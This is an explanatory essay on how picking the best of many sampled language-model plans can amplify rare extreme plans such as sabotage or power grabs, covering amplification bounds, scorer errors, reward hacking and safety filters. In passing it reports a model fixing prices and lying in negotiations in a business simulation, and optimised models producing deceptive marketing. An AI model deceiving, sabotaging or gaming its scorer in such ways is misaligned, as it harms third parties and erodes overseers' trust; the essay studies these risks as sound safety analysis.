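# Selecting among many sampled plans from a human-like distribution, and how far selection reaches into rare, extreme plans

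## Plans, a human-like distribution and selection among samples

Selection among sampled plans improves a language model's decisions by having the system write many plans for the same goal, score each one and carry out the best. Developers use the method widely because it improves results without changing the model, but it weakens one argument that the model is safe. A model trained on human writing mostly proposes plans that people might propose, and people seldom propose to seize power. That is a fairly good reason to expect a single plan drawn at random to be about as safe as a person's. It is a weaker reason to trust the best of a thousand plans, because a plan that turns up once in a thousand draws can still have the highest score.

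A plan here is a sequence of actions, or a text describing one, that a system can propose, score and carry out. An extreme plan seizes power or removes other people's control, whatever goal it serves. For example, a plan to end traffic deaths by first taking over the government would be extreme.

### How a language model assigns probabilities to plans

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows how these small predictions add up to a distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

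P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

A written plan is text, so the model gives a probability to every plan that anyone could write in its vocabulary. The usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so no plan is strictly impossible.

Any exact text is very improbable, though. If every token in a plan had a probability of one half, a 100-token plan would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Rarity is therefore meaningful only for kinds of plan, such as all the texts that propose cutting the price or all those that propose sabotage, however they are worded. The tail of the distribution consists of plans whose kind has a very low total probability.

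The model's plans resemble human proposals because of how it is trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of text in its training corpus. For each token in the corpus, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 30% of the business proposals with a certain opening go on to recommend a lower price, a model that gives this continuation a probability of 30% will do better on average than one that gives it 5% or 90%. As Aboulalaâ stresses, high probability means that a text is typical of the corpus, not that it is correct.

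The distribution includes human motives as well as human phrasing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David wants it too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. Predicting a story like this requires some model of what David wants. The example also shows that small acts of sabotage are well within the range of what a base model will write.

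The resemblance has limits, and some of them matter most in the tail. The corpus records what people write, which differs from what they would do or seriously recommend. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training data to a camera. In this analogy, the model predicts what the camera would show and has no other access to the world. The training data includes thrillers, histories and crime reports, so sabotage may be more common in the text than in real boardrooms.

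Training also penalises omissions more directly than inventions. A model incurs a large penalty for giving almost no probability to something people did write, while probability given to things nobody writes is penalised only because it leaves less for real text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats the training penalty as a measure of how well the model covers human text. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out, and that later optimisation can amplify that probability. Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no one can build, but the reasoning gives grounds to expect plans in the tail that no person would have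 proposed. Long plans are a further concern because the model adds one token at a time to real human text during training but builds on its own output in use, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes how errors then accumulate.

### Prompts and the reference distribution

A prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", but the reverse after "Can you eat". A longer prompt can change the probabilities of whole plans in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as conditioning, in which the model predicts what would come next if the words of the prompt had appeared in its training data.

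A request for a business plan makes recipes and love letters very unlikely and business plans more likely, but those plans are not necessarily decent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt which states that the writer is a good person with a certain task, and that a description of their approach follows. It points out that a bad person who thinks of themselves as good also fits this prompt. Adding that the person is extremely capable leads to better plans but also raises the odds of a bad outcome.

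The reference distribution is the distribution a system draws its plans from before any selection. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. With a base model and an ordinary prompt, it should be fairly close to what people would propose, and so much narrower than the space of all writable plans from which *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* imagines a random draw. Most models in public use have also gone through post-training, meaning all training after text prediction, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Post-training changes the distribution, so a result for a base model may not hold for the assistant a company builds from it.

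### From sampling to execution

The sampler draws plans from the reference distribution, one token at a time. Aboulalaâ compares choosing each token to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each possible next token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. The piece the dart hits is the next token, and the throws repeat until the plan ends. In practice, developers adjust the pieces first. A setting called temperature makes the small pieces larger or smaller, and truncation removes the smallest.

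Truncation is meant to keep implausible tokens out of a text. If such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text sampled without truncation will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the text may go wrong. But truncation may not remove an odd plan, because the plan can consist entirely of ordinary words. A proposal to sabotage a competitor, for example, can be written without any token that would look out of place in a business memo.

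A scorer then ranks the sampled plans. It may be a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings), a test, a simulator or a person. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the common automated scorer as a program that turns an answer, or the record of an agent's actions, into a single number. A selection rule uses the scores to choose a plan. Best-of-n draws n plans independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The quantilizer, a more cautious rule, picks at random from the top fraction. Finally, the chosen plan goes to people or to an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) for execution.

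Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, call it standard to sample several outputs in parallel and then combine them or keep the best. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, apply the same idea to agents, running up to 100 on one task. The gains can be large even with a small scorer. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a scorer with four billion parameters chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

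The scorer examined those agents' work after they had acted in a test environment. Many real plans can't be tested first, so the scorer has only a description to judge. A plan can sound convincing and still fail, so it helps to have a separate word, "workable", for a plan that would succeed if carried out by those who have it.

### The contract example

Suppose a firm is competing with one rival for a supply contract. It asks a language model for a way to win and samples a thousand plans. Most involve a lower price, faster delivery or an early meeting with the buyer's engineers. One involves writing the bid in verse, and another involves sabotaging the rival so that its bid never arrives.

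The scorer estimates only the chance of winning the contract. If it gives the best of the pricing plans 55%, the verse 5% and the sabotage 90%, best-of-n picks the sabotage. Every part has worked as designed. The sampler drew plans in proportion to their probability, and the scorer's estimates may even be accurate, but the score did not include the harm to the rival or the crime. Such sabotage is far less extreme than seizing power, but it resembles a small version of an extreme plan because it wins by removing other people's control over the outcome.

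The bid in verse was as rare as the sabotage plan but scored near the bottom. Selection by score favors rare plans only when they score well, and text that is unusual is probably worse than average in most cases. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) found preliminary evidence that people prefer text whose probability is close to what is typical for human language, and rate text lower when it is much more predictable or much more surprising.

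The amplification factor measures how far it reaches. This is a plan's probability after selection divided by its probability in the reference distribution:

amplification factor = P(plan after selection) / P(plan in the reference distribution)

If sabotage plans make up 0.1% of the reference distribution and 60% of the plans chosen over many repetitions of the whole procedure, their amplification factor is 600. One batch can't establish this figure, because the next thousand samples might contain no sabotage plans, or three. The factor for these plans can't exceed 1,000, because no probability can exceed 1. A plan with a high factor can still be very unlikely to be chosen. For example, a plan with a probability of one in a billion in the reference distribution and a factor of 600 would be chosen with a probability of less than one in a million.

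A firm could plausibly leave such a choice to a model and a score, since language models can already generate and evaluate plans passably. In the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), strategies generated by a model attracted at least as much investor interest as those of entrepreneurs admitted to a leading European startup accelerator. The model's evaluations of business plans also correlated with those of experienced investors. Investor interest shows that a plan is convincing, but not whether it would work.

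Scores that count only one thing are also common. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and the headline score is its final account balance. In another business simulation, with instructions to maximise profits, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, according to Marks and colleagues. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models for success in simulated markets and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even under explicit instructions to be truthful. These two results make it plausible that dishonest plans often score well when only success is scored, but they don't give an amplification factor for picking the best of many samples, because neither used that method.

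### Whether selection leaves rare plans rare

If extreme plans are rare among human proposals, does selection leave them rare? The answer depends on how rare they are in the reference distribution, how strongly selection favours them, and whether they would work. One can write the chance that a system chooses an extreme plan and succeeds with it as a product:

P(successful extreme plan) = p × A × w

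Here p is the probability of extreme plans in the reference distribution, A is their amplification factor, and w is the share of the chosen extreme plans that are workable. If p is one in a billion, A is 1,000 and w is one in ten, their product is one in ten million. Nobody knows these inputs well, and plausible guesses for p alone can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Rarity also varies with the request. Plans for taking control of institutions are surely less rare in the reference distribution for a prompt about reforming a national economy than in the one for a prompt about office chairs. How the scorer rates extreme plans matters a great deal if their probability is one in a thousand, but hardly at all if it is one in a trillion, because a batch of a thousand will then almost never contain one.

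Some researchers expect extreme plans to score well because money, access and control over others help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Cohen and colleagues cite a formal version by Turner and colleagues (2021), who defined power as the ability to accomplish a randomly sampled goal and found that reward-maximising policies tend to seek it.

If the firm's scorer subtracted enough for lawbreaking or for harm to the rival, the sabotage plan would rank at the bottom and its amplification factor would drop below one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a general trade-off in which drawing more samples and keeping the best makes the chosen actions more powerful but also moves them further from the distribution we had reason to trust. A commenter on the essay thought this trade-off fairly unimportant compared with the possibility that the training distribution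 was already unsafe. The disagreement is about whether p or A is the greater concern.

An accurate scorer would rank a power grab low if it could not succeed, so it would favour extreme plans only where some of them work. A scorer that rewards plans for sounding convincing could choose one that is bound to fail, and a failed attempt can still do serious damage.

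## How picking the best of n samples changes the odds of a rare plan

Picking the best of n samples multiplies a rare plan's probability by at most n. It gets close to that limit only for plans that the scorer ranks near the very top, and it makes most other plans less likely.

### The chance of drawing a rare plan

Let p be the probability of some kind of plan in the reference distribution. A single draw misses that kind with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. What remains is the coverage, the chance that at least one of the n samples is of the kind in question:

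coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Coverage is never more than np, because n draws produce np plans of this kind on average, and the chance of getting at least one can't be larger than that average. When np is well below 1, coverage is almost equal to np.

If the rare plan outscores everything else, the system picks it whenever it draws it, so the coverage is also the chance that the system chooses the plan. Dividing by p gives the amplification factor. For a plan with a probability of one in a million, the results are:

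| Samples (n) | np | Chance that best-of-n picks the plan | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | just under 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.995% | about 9,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% | about 632,000 |

Picking the best of n samples multiplies a rare plan's probability by a factor that stays close to n at first and then levels off, because it can't exceed 1/p, where p is the plan's probability in a single draw. A million draws miss a one-in-a-million plan 37% of the time, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

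Whatever scorer is used, picking the best of n samples can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. Sriraman and Block (2026) give this limit as a general property of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Even a malicious scorer can't break it, since it can only choose among plans that the sampler has drawn. The limit also holds when the draws aren't independent, so near-duplicate samples change the exact chance that a plan is drawn but not the limit.

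The ceiling adds up over repeated use, so the limit on the expected number of extreme plans chosen grows with the total number of samples across all users. Suppose that, for every request, each sampled plan has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being extreme, and that a system answers a billion requests by picking the best of 1,000 samples. It draws a trillion plans in total, so the expected number of extreme plans it chooses could be as high as one.

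An average value of p can also mislead. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It solved 15.8% of test problems with one attempt and 59.8% with 64. If the model had a 15.8% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, 64 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. The shortfall suggests that the chance varied a lot between problems, and that some were easy for the model while others were almost impossible.

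The probability of an extreme plan probably varies just as much between requests. It might average one in a million because it is 0.1% for one request in a thousand and almost zero for the rest. With a scorer that ranks extreme plans first, best-of-1,000 would then choose one for 63% of those unusual requests and for hardly any of the others.

### How rank sets the amplification factor

Few plans outscore everything else. Let u be a plan's score quantile, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below it, and assume for now that no two plans tie. The plan wins if it turns up in one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. There are n places where it could turn up, each with probability p, and the others all score lower with probability u^(n−1). The chance that it wins is therefore about n·p·u^(n−1), and dividing by p gives

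amplification factor = n·u^(n−1)

This formula treats the plan as too rare to appear twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version. The probability that all n samples score no higher than a given plan is (u + p)^n, and the probability that they all score strictly lower is u^n. The difference, (u + p)^n − u^n, is the chance of choosing that plan. For small p, this is close to the simpler formula.

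The factor n·u^(n−1) reaches n only at u = 1, and it falls away quickly below that:

| Score quantile of the plan | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.02 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90th percentile | 3.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 99th percentile | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | 9.9 | 91 | 368 |
| Very top | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Best-of-100 makes a plan at the 90th percentile more than 300 times less likely than a single draw would, because about ten of the hundred samples will usually score higher, and the plan is rejected if even one does. Only plans in the top 4.5% become more likely at n = 100, and only those in the top 0.7% at n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a formula for the total probability that shifts from plans that become less likely to plans that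 become more likely, which is up to 94.5% for best-of-100.

Drawing more samples can therefore make a plan less likely to be chosen, even when a smaller increase would have made it more likely. Heavy selection favors an extreme plan only if almost no ordinary plan scores as high. For a plan at the 99th percentile, the factor peaks at about 37 when n is close to 100, then falls toward zero because larger samples usually include a better plan. In the contract example, where sabotage plans had a probability of 0.1%, best-of-1,000 would choose one 63% of the time if the scorer ranked them above everything else. If the scorer ranked them at the 99th percentile instead, the chance of choosing one would be below 0.01%.

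Some scorers only pass or fail a plan, as a software test does. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) includes the exact result for this case. If a fraction s of the reference distribution passes, every passing plan has the same amplification factor, (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s, which is at most 1/s. If 10% of plans pass, a rare extreme plan that passes becomes at most ten times as likely, however many samples are drawn. A coarse score therefore gives some protection against rare plans, because it can't rank them above the ordinary plans that also pass. A very hard test gives much less protection, because 1/s is large.

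Extreme plans as a group will also have a range of scores, from hopeless to excellent, and only the best of them matter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-n as a contest between the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. It proves that if both groups' scores follow bell curves, the group with the wider spread almost always supplies the top score once n is large enough, even if its average is lower. The paper mainly concerns wrong answers that an imperfect scorer overrates, but the same mathematics applies to plans that deserve their scores.

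Suppose ordinary plans score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One plan in a thousand is extreme, and extreme plans score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A batch of 1,000 will contain about one extreme plan, which probably scores between 20 and 60, while the best ordinary plan scores about 82. A batch of a million will contain about 1,000 extreme plans, and the best of these scores about 105, compared with about 99 for the best ordinary plan. Tests with small batches could therefore make a system that picks the highest-scoring plan look safe, even if it would usually pick an extreme plan from a batch of a million.

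The benefits of larger batches may not grow as fast as this risk. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 increases that maximum only from 99.0% to 99.9%, but it raises the limit on amplification tenfold. However, the win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen plan is, and for a hard goal that may be what the user wants.

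### The KL divergence of best-of-n

KL divergence describes the whole shift with one number. It is the average logarithm of the amplification factor, taken over the plans that the system ends up choosing. For a chosen plan at quantile u, that logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The chosen plan's quantile behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of log u for that largest number is −1/n. The result is

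KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the answer is in nats. For n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. That is a factor of about 370, so selection makes a typical chosen plan a few hundred times as likely as before.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

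The bound is close when every output is so improbable that a batch is unlikely to contain the same one twice. It becomes loose when n is large enough that the sampler draws the chosen output many times. Beirami and colleagues found that it was already loose at about 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which has few likely answers. Long plans rarely repeat word for word, so the bound should be more accurate for them, provided the scorer can tell them apart. Mroueh showed that the bound is exact when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. A pass-or-fail test is far from meeting that condition, and if 10% of plans pass, the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

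Even an exact KL divergence is a poor guide to rare plans, because it is an average over all plans. For example, a method other than best-of-n could raise a one-in-a-million plan to 1% and scale everything else down slightly. The plan would become 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.08 nats. Best-of-two has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats and can't do more than double the plan's probability. Best-of-n protects against rare plans because it can't make any plan more than n times as likely, and a method with an equally small KL divergence may have no such limit.

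Evidence about how selection affects quality is also easier to get for small shifts. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) developed a way to forecast how much human ratings will improve when a system favours items with high scores. They checked the forecasts for shifts of up to 0.10 nats, about half of what best-of-two can produce.

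### Counting selection in bits

Measuring selection in bits makes it easier to see which plans are out of reach. One bit doubles a plan's probability, so a plan of probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits to become nearly certain, which is about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand plan and 20 for one in a million. Best-of-n provides at most log₂ n bits for any plan, so each additional bit requires twice as many samples.

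If a plan has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, picking the best of a million samples can raise that to at most 10⁻¹⁴. This is a gain of about 20 bits, where each bit doubles the probability. Making the plan likely would take about 66 bits, or about 10²⁰ samples. At a million samples per second, drawing that many would take more than three million years.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation a method applies. For best-of-n, this grows only with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before further optimisation made the results worse. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, so the post describes it as suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

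A system can also keep sampling until a plan reaches a required score, instead of fixing n in advance. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of the reference distribution meets the requirement, the method takes 1/w draws on average and makes every qualifying plan exactly 1/w times as likely. Rare plans still take many draws to find, but there is no fixed limit on the number of draws. If only 10⁻²⁰ of plans met the requirement, the system would need 10²⁰ draws on average, and it would keep sampling unless someone had set a maximum.

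The 66-bit figure applies to a whole kind of plan rather than one exact text, under the prompt in use. It covers only selection among finished plans. A system that selects after every step can accumulate bits much faster.

### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n always takes the top plan, so the only way to weaken the selection is to draw fewer samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a second control. The system draws n plans and scores them as before, but then picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to

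e^(score/λ)

The number λ is a temperature applied to scores, not tokens. When λ is close to zero, the top-scoring plan is nearly always chosen, as in ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, all n plans have almost the same chance of being chosen, and the result is close to a single draw from the reference distribution.

As n grows with λ fixed, the method approaches what statisticians call a tilted distribution. In this distribution, each plan's reference probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ), and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference has a higher average score. The 2025 paper proved that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence still separating the tilted distribution from the method's output is at most

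sinh²(1/(2λ))/n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The remaining gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. The constant depends heavily on λ. About 140 samples are enough to guarantee a gap below 0.01 nats when λ is 0.5, but the guarantee needs about 550,000 when λ is 0.1. At very low temperatures, the tilted distribution puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring plan, and the sampler has to find that plan before the method can choose it.

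For rare plans, the more useful result is a limit that doesn't grow with n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derived an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n. For scores between 0 and R, it is the logarithm of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R/λ))

This expression, without the logarithm, also limits the amplification factor of every individual plan. A plan reaches the limit when it has the maximum score and all its rivals have the minimum. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.2, the limit is about 129 for n = 1,000, and it never rises above about 148, even with unlimited samples. Aminian and colleagues also found in an experiment that softer selection reduced the damage from large n when the scorer was weak.

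The protection also weakens selection among ordinary plans. In the contract example, suppose a batch of 1,000 contains one sabotage plan with an estimated 90% chance of winning the contract, and the other 999 plans each have about a 50% chance. Best-of-n always picks the sabotage plan. Soft best-of-n picks it 75% of the time at λ = 0.05 and 5% of the time at λ = 0.1. But at λ = 0.1, a pricing plan with a 55% chance of winning would be only 1.6 times as likely to be picked as one with a 50% chance, so the firm would lose most of the benefit of drawing a thousand plans.

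## Errors in the scorer and which plans they favour

The best-of-n limit holds for any scorer, but a scorer's mistakes affect which plans come close to it. A plan can win because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and in a large batch the winner's score is usually too high.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose each score is the plan's true value plus an independent random error. True values average 50, errors average zero, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. In a batch of 1,000, the top score is about 96 on average, but the plan that gets it has an average true value of only about 73, because a score that high usually takes both a good plan and a large positive error. The best plan in the batch has a true value of about 82 on average, and best-of-n usually doesn't select it.

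The expected true value of a plan with a given score is

mean + (score − mean) × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. They are equal here, so half of the winner's lead over the average plan is error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

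Selection still helps in this example, because 73 is well above 50. A million samples would raise the winner's true value to about 84, but would also widen the gap between its score and true value from 23 points to 34.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors almost never happen if a scorer's errors follow a bell curve. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The distribution of errors therefore affects how strongly a very high score indicates a good plan.

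Suppose one plan in ten is good, with a true value of 10, and the rest are worth 0. The table shows the chance that a plan with a given score is good, for error distributions of similar typical size. The Laplace distribution is the borderline case, in which each extra point of error lowers the probability by a constant factor. The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

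| Score | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 23% | 25% |
| 50 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 23% | 10% |

A good plan needs an error of 90 to score 100, and a worthless one needs an error of 100. Under the bell curve, an error of 90 is more than 13,000 times as likely as an error of 100. Under the heavy-tailed distribution it is only 1.5 times as likely, so a score of 100 is weak evidence that the plan is good.

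Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that best-of-n follows the same pattern when true values have a fixed range. As n grows, the average true value of the chosen plan approaches the maximum with bell-curve errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the average eventually falls back to that of a single random draw, even if a moderate number of samples helps. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar contrast for a system that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises.

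These results assume that the size of an error doesn't depend on the plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the scorer makes errors only on mediocre plans. Although these errors follow a bell curve, the highest scores come from mediocre plans. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can end up worse than a random draw if errors are largest for the worst plans. In one of their simulations, such a scorer caused a decline despite a rank accuracy of 0.83.

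Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Other experiments had nevertheless found that strong optimisation reduces quality, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on true value.

### Measured declines

Measuring a decline requires a standard of true quality, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and used them as imperfect scorers. As optimisation against these scorers increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. In the 2022 version of the paper, they report that the curves changed smoothly with the size of the imperfect scorer, which made the results predictable. In *Revisiting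 scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their new formula, which also accounts for the amount of training data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Declines are far from universal at moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, with 32 answers per prompt. Clear failures were rare, and all were in coding.

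Such tests can't rule out a decline at larger n. Gui and colleagues proved that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, the average quality of their best-of-n choices differs by at most nδ times the range of true values. Errors confined to the top millionth of plans therefore have almost no effect on a test with 32 samples, but a system that draws a million samples will often choose one of those plans.

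### Why average accuracy is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline in terms of average error. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error over the reference distribution. Best-of-n can make any plan up to n times as likely, so the average squared error over the chosen plans can be up to n times as large. The loss from overrated plans can therefore grow as

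√n × ε

A larger batch is also more likely to contain a good plan, so quality can improve before it declines. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss can grow at about this rate.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and the scorer rates every other plan correctly and below 1. The scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 picks a worthless plan 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time.

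Huang and colleagues also give a limit for every method that works by sampling and scoring. They compare the method with a target distribution of better plans, and measure coverage by the average amplification factor needed to turn the reference distribution into the target. (This is a different use of the word from coverage as the chance of drawing a rare plan.) If that average is C, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about

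¼ × √C × ε

in the worst case. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the good plans are rare, C is large, and a small average error can be costly whatever the selection rule.

### Hedging and pessimistic selection

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of plans with known true values to find the point where more selection stops helping. It can adjust either n or the temperature in soft best-of-n. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and true value for the top 5%. From about n = 50 onward, the best hedged setting gave a true value 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did.

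Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues' later theorem allows as many turns as there are in the graph of true value against score rank, so a scorer with an irregular pattern of errors could produce several. Stopping at the first decline is sure to be best only if that graph has a single peak.

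Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the strength of selection from the number of samples. It aims for an amplification factor of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

for each plan. The user sets β, and the algorithm finds the value of λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to R, no plan's factor can exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 11, even with a million samples. This limit matters for extreme plans because it holds however badly the scorer overrates them.

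The pessimistic method helped most with weak scorers. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 answers per school mathematics problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method increased it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n increased accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant.

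Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They measure success by win rate against a fresh sample, and the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its performance still declines when n is too large, so they propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of plans, as a quantilizer does.

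The two results differ mainly in what they count as a loss. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one count equally against the win rate, so it can stay high even if a system occasionally chooses a catastrophic plan. For extreme plans the size of the loss matters, so Huang and colleagues' measure is more relevant, provided that "true value" includes the harm.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it holds back good but unusual answers along with bad ones. Their alternative, caution, penalises answers individually. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from each answer's score.

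On the same school mathematics benchmark, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy with ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With caution added, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. The results were less reassuring on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems unlike the network's training data. Accuracy with ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and with caution added it still fell to 11.0%. Ranking by the penalty alone, without the reward model, gave 22.1%.

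The network doesn't measure how rare a plan's content is, so caution might not count against extreme plans even though they are rare. A sabotage plan written in ordinary business language could score as typical, while an original but harmless plan could receive a large penalty.

All these methods choose a plan even when every plan is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that reward models usually learn from comparisons that show which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. In their experiments, best-of-n accepted more than twice as many unacceptable answers at n = 32 as at n = 1. They trained a reward model on data in which people could also reject every option, and let the system decline to answer. This reduced false acceptances by 70%.

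### Selection after a safety filter

Developers can also put a safety filter before the scorer. The filter rejects plans it classifies as unsafe, and the system picks the highest-scoring plan that passes. If the filter misses an unsafe plan and that plan scores highest, the system picks it.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term safety hacking for cases where the chosen output passes the filter but is unsafe. They separate contamination, the unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, from amplification, the extent to which the scorer then favours them. If 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the system chooses one 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. More generally, they prove that if unsafe outputs dominate the highest scores among those that pass,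 the chance of choosing one approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. This can happen even when the average errors of both the filter and the scorer are tiny.

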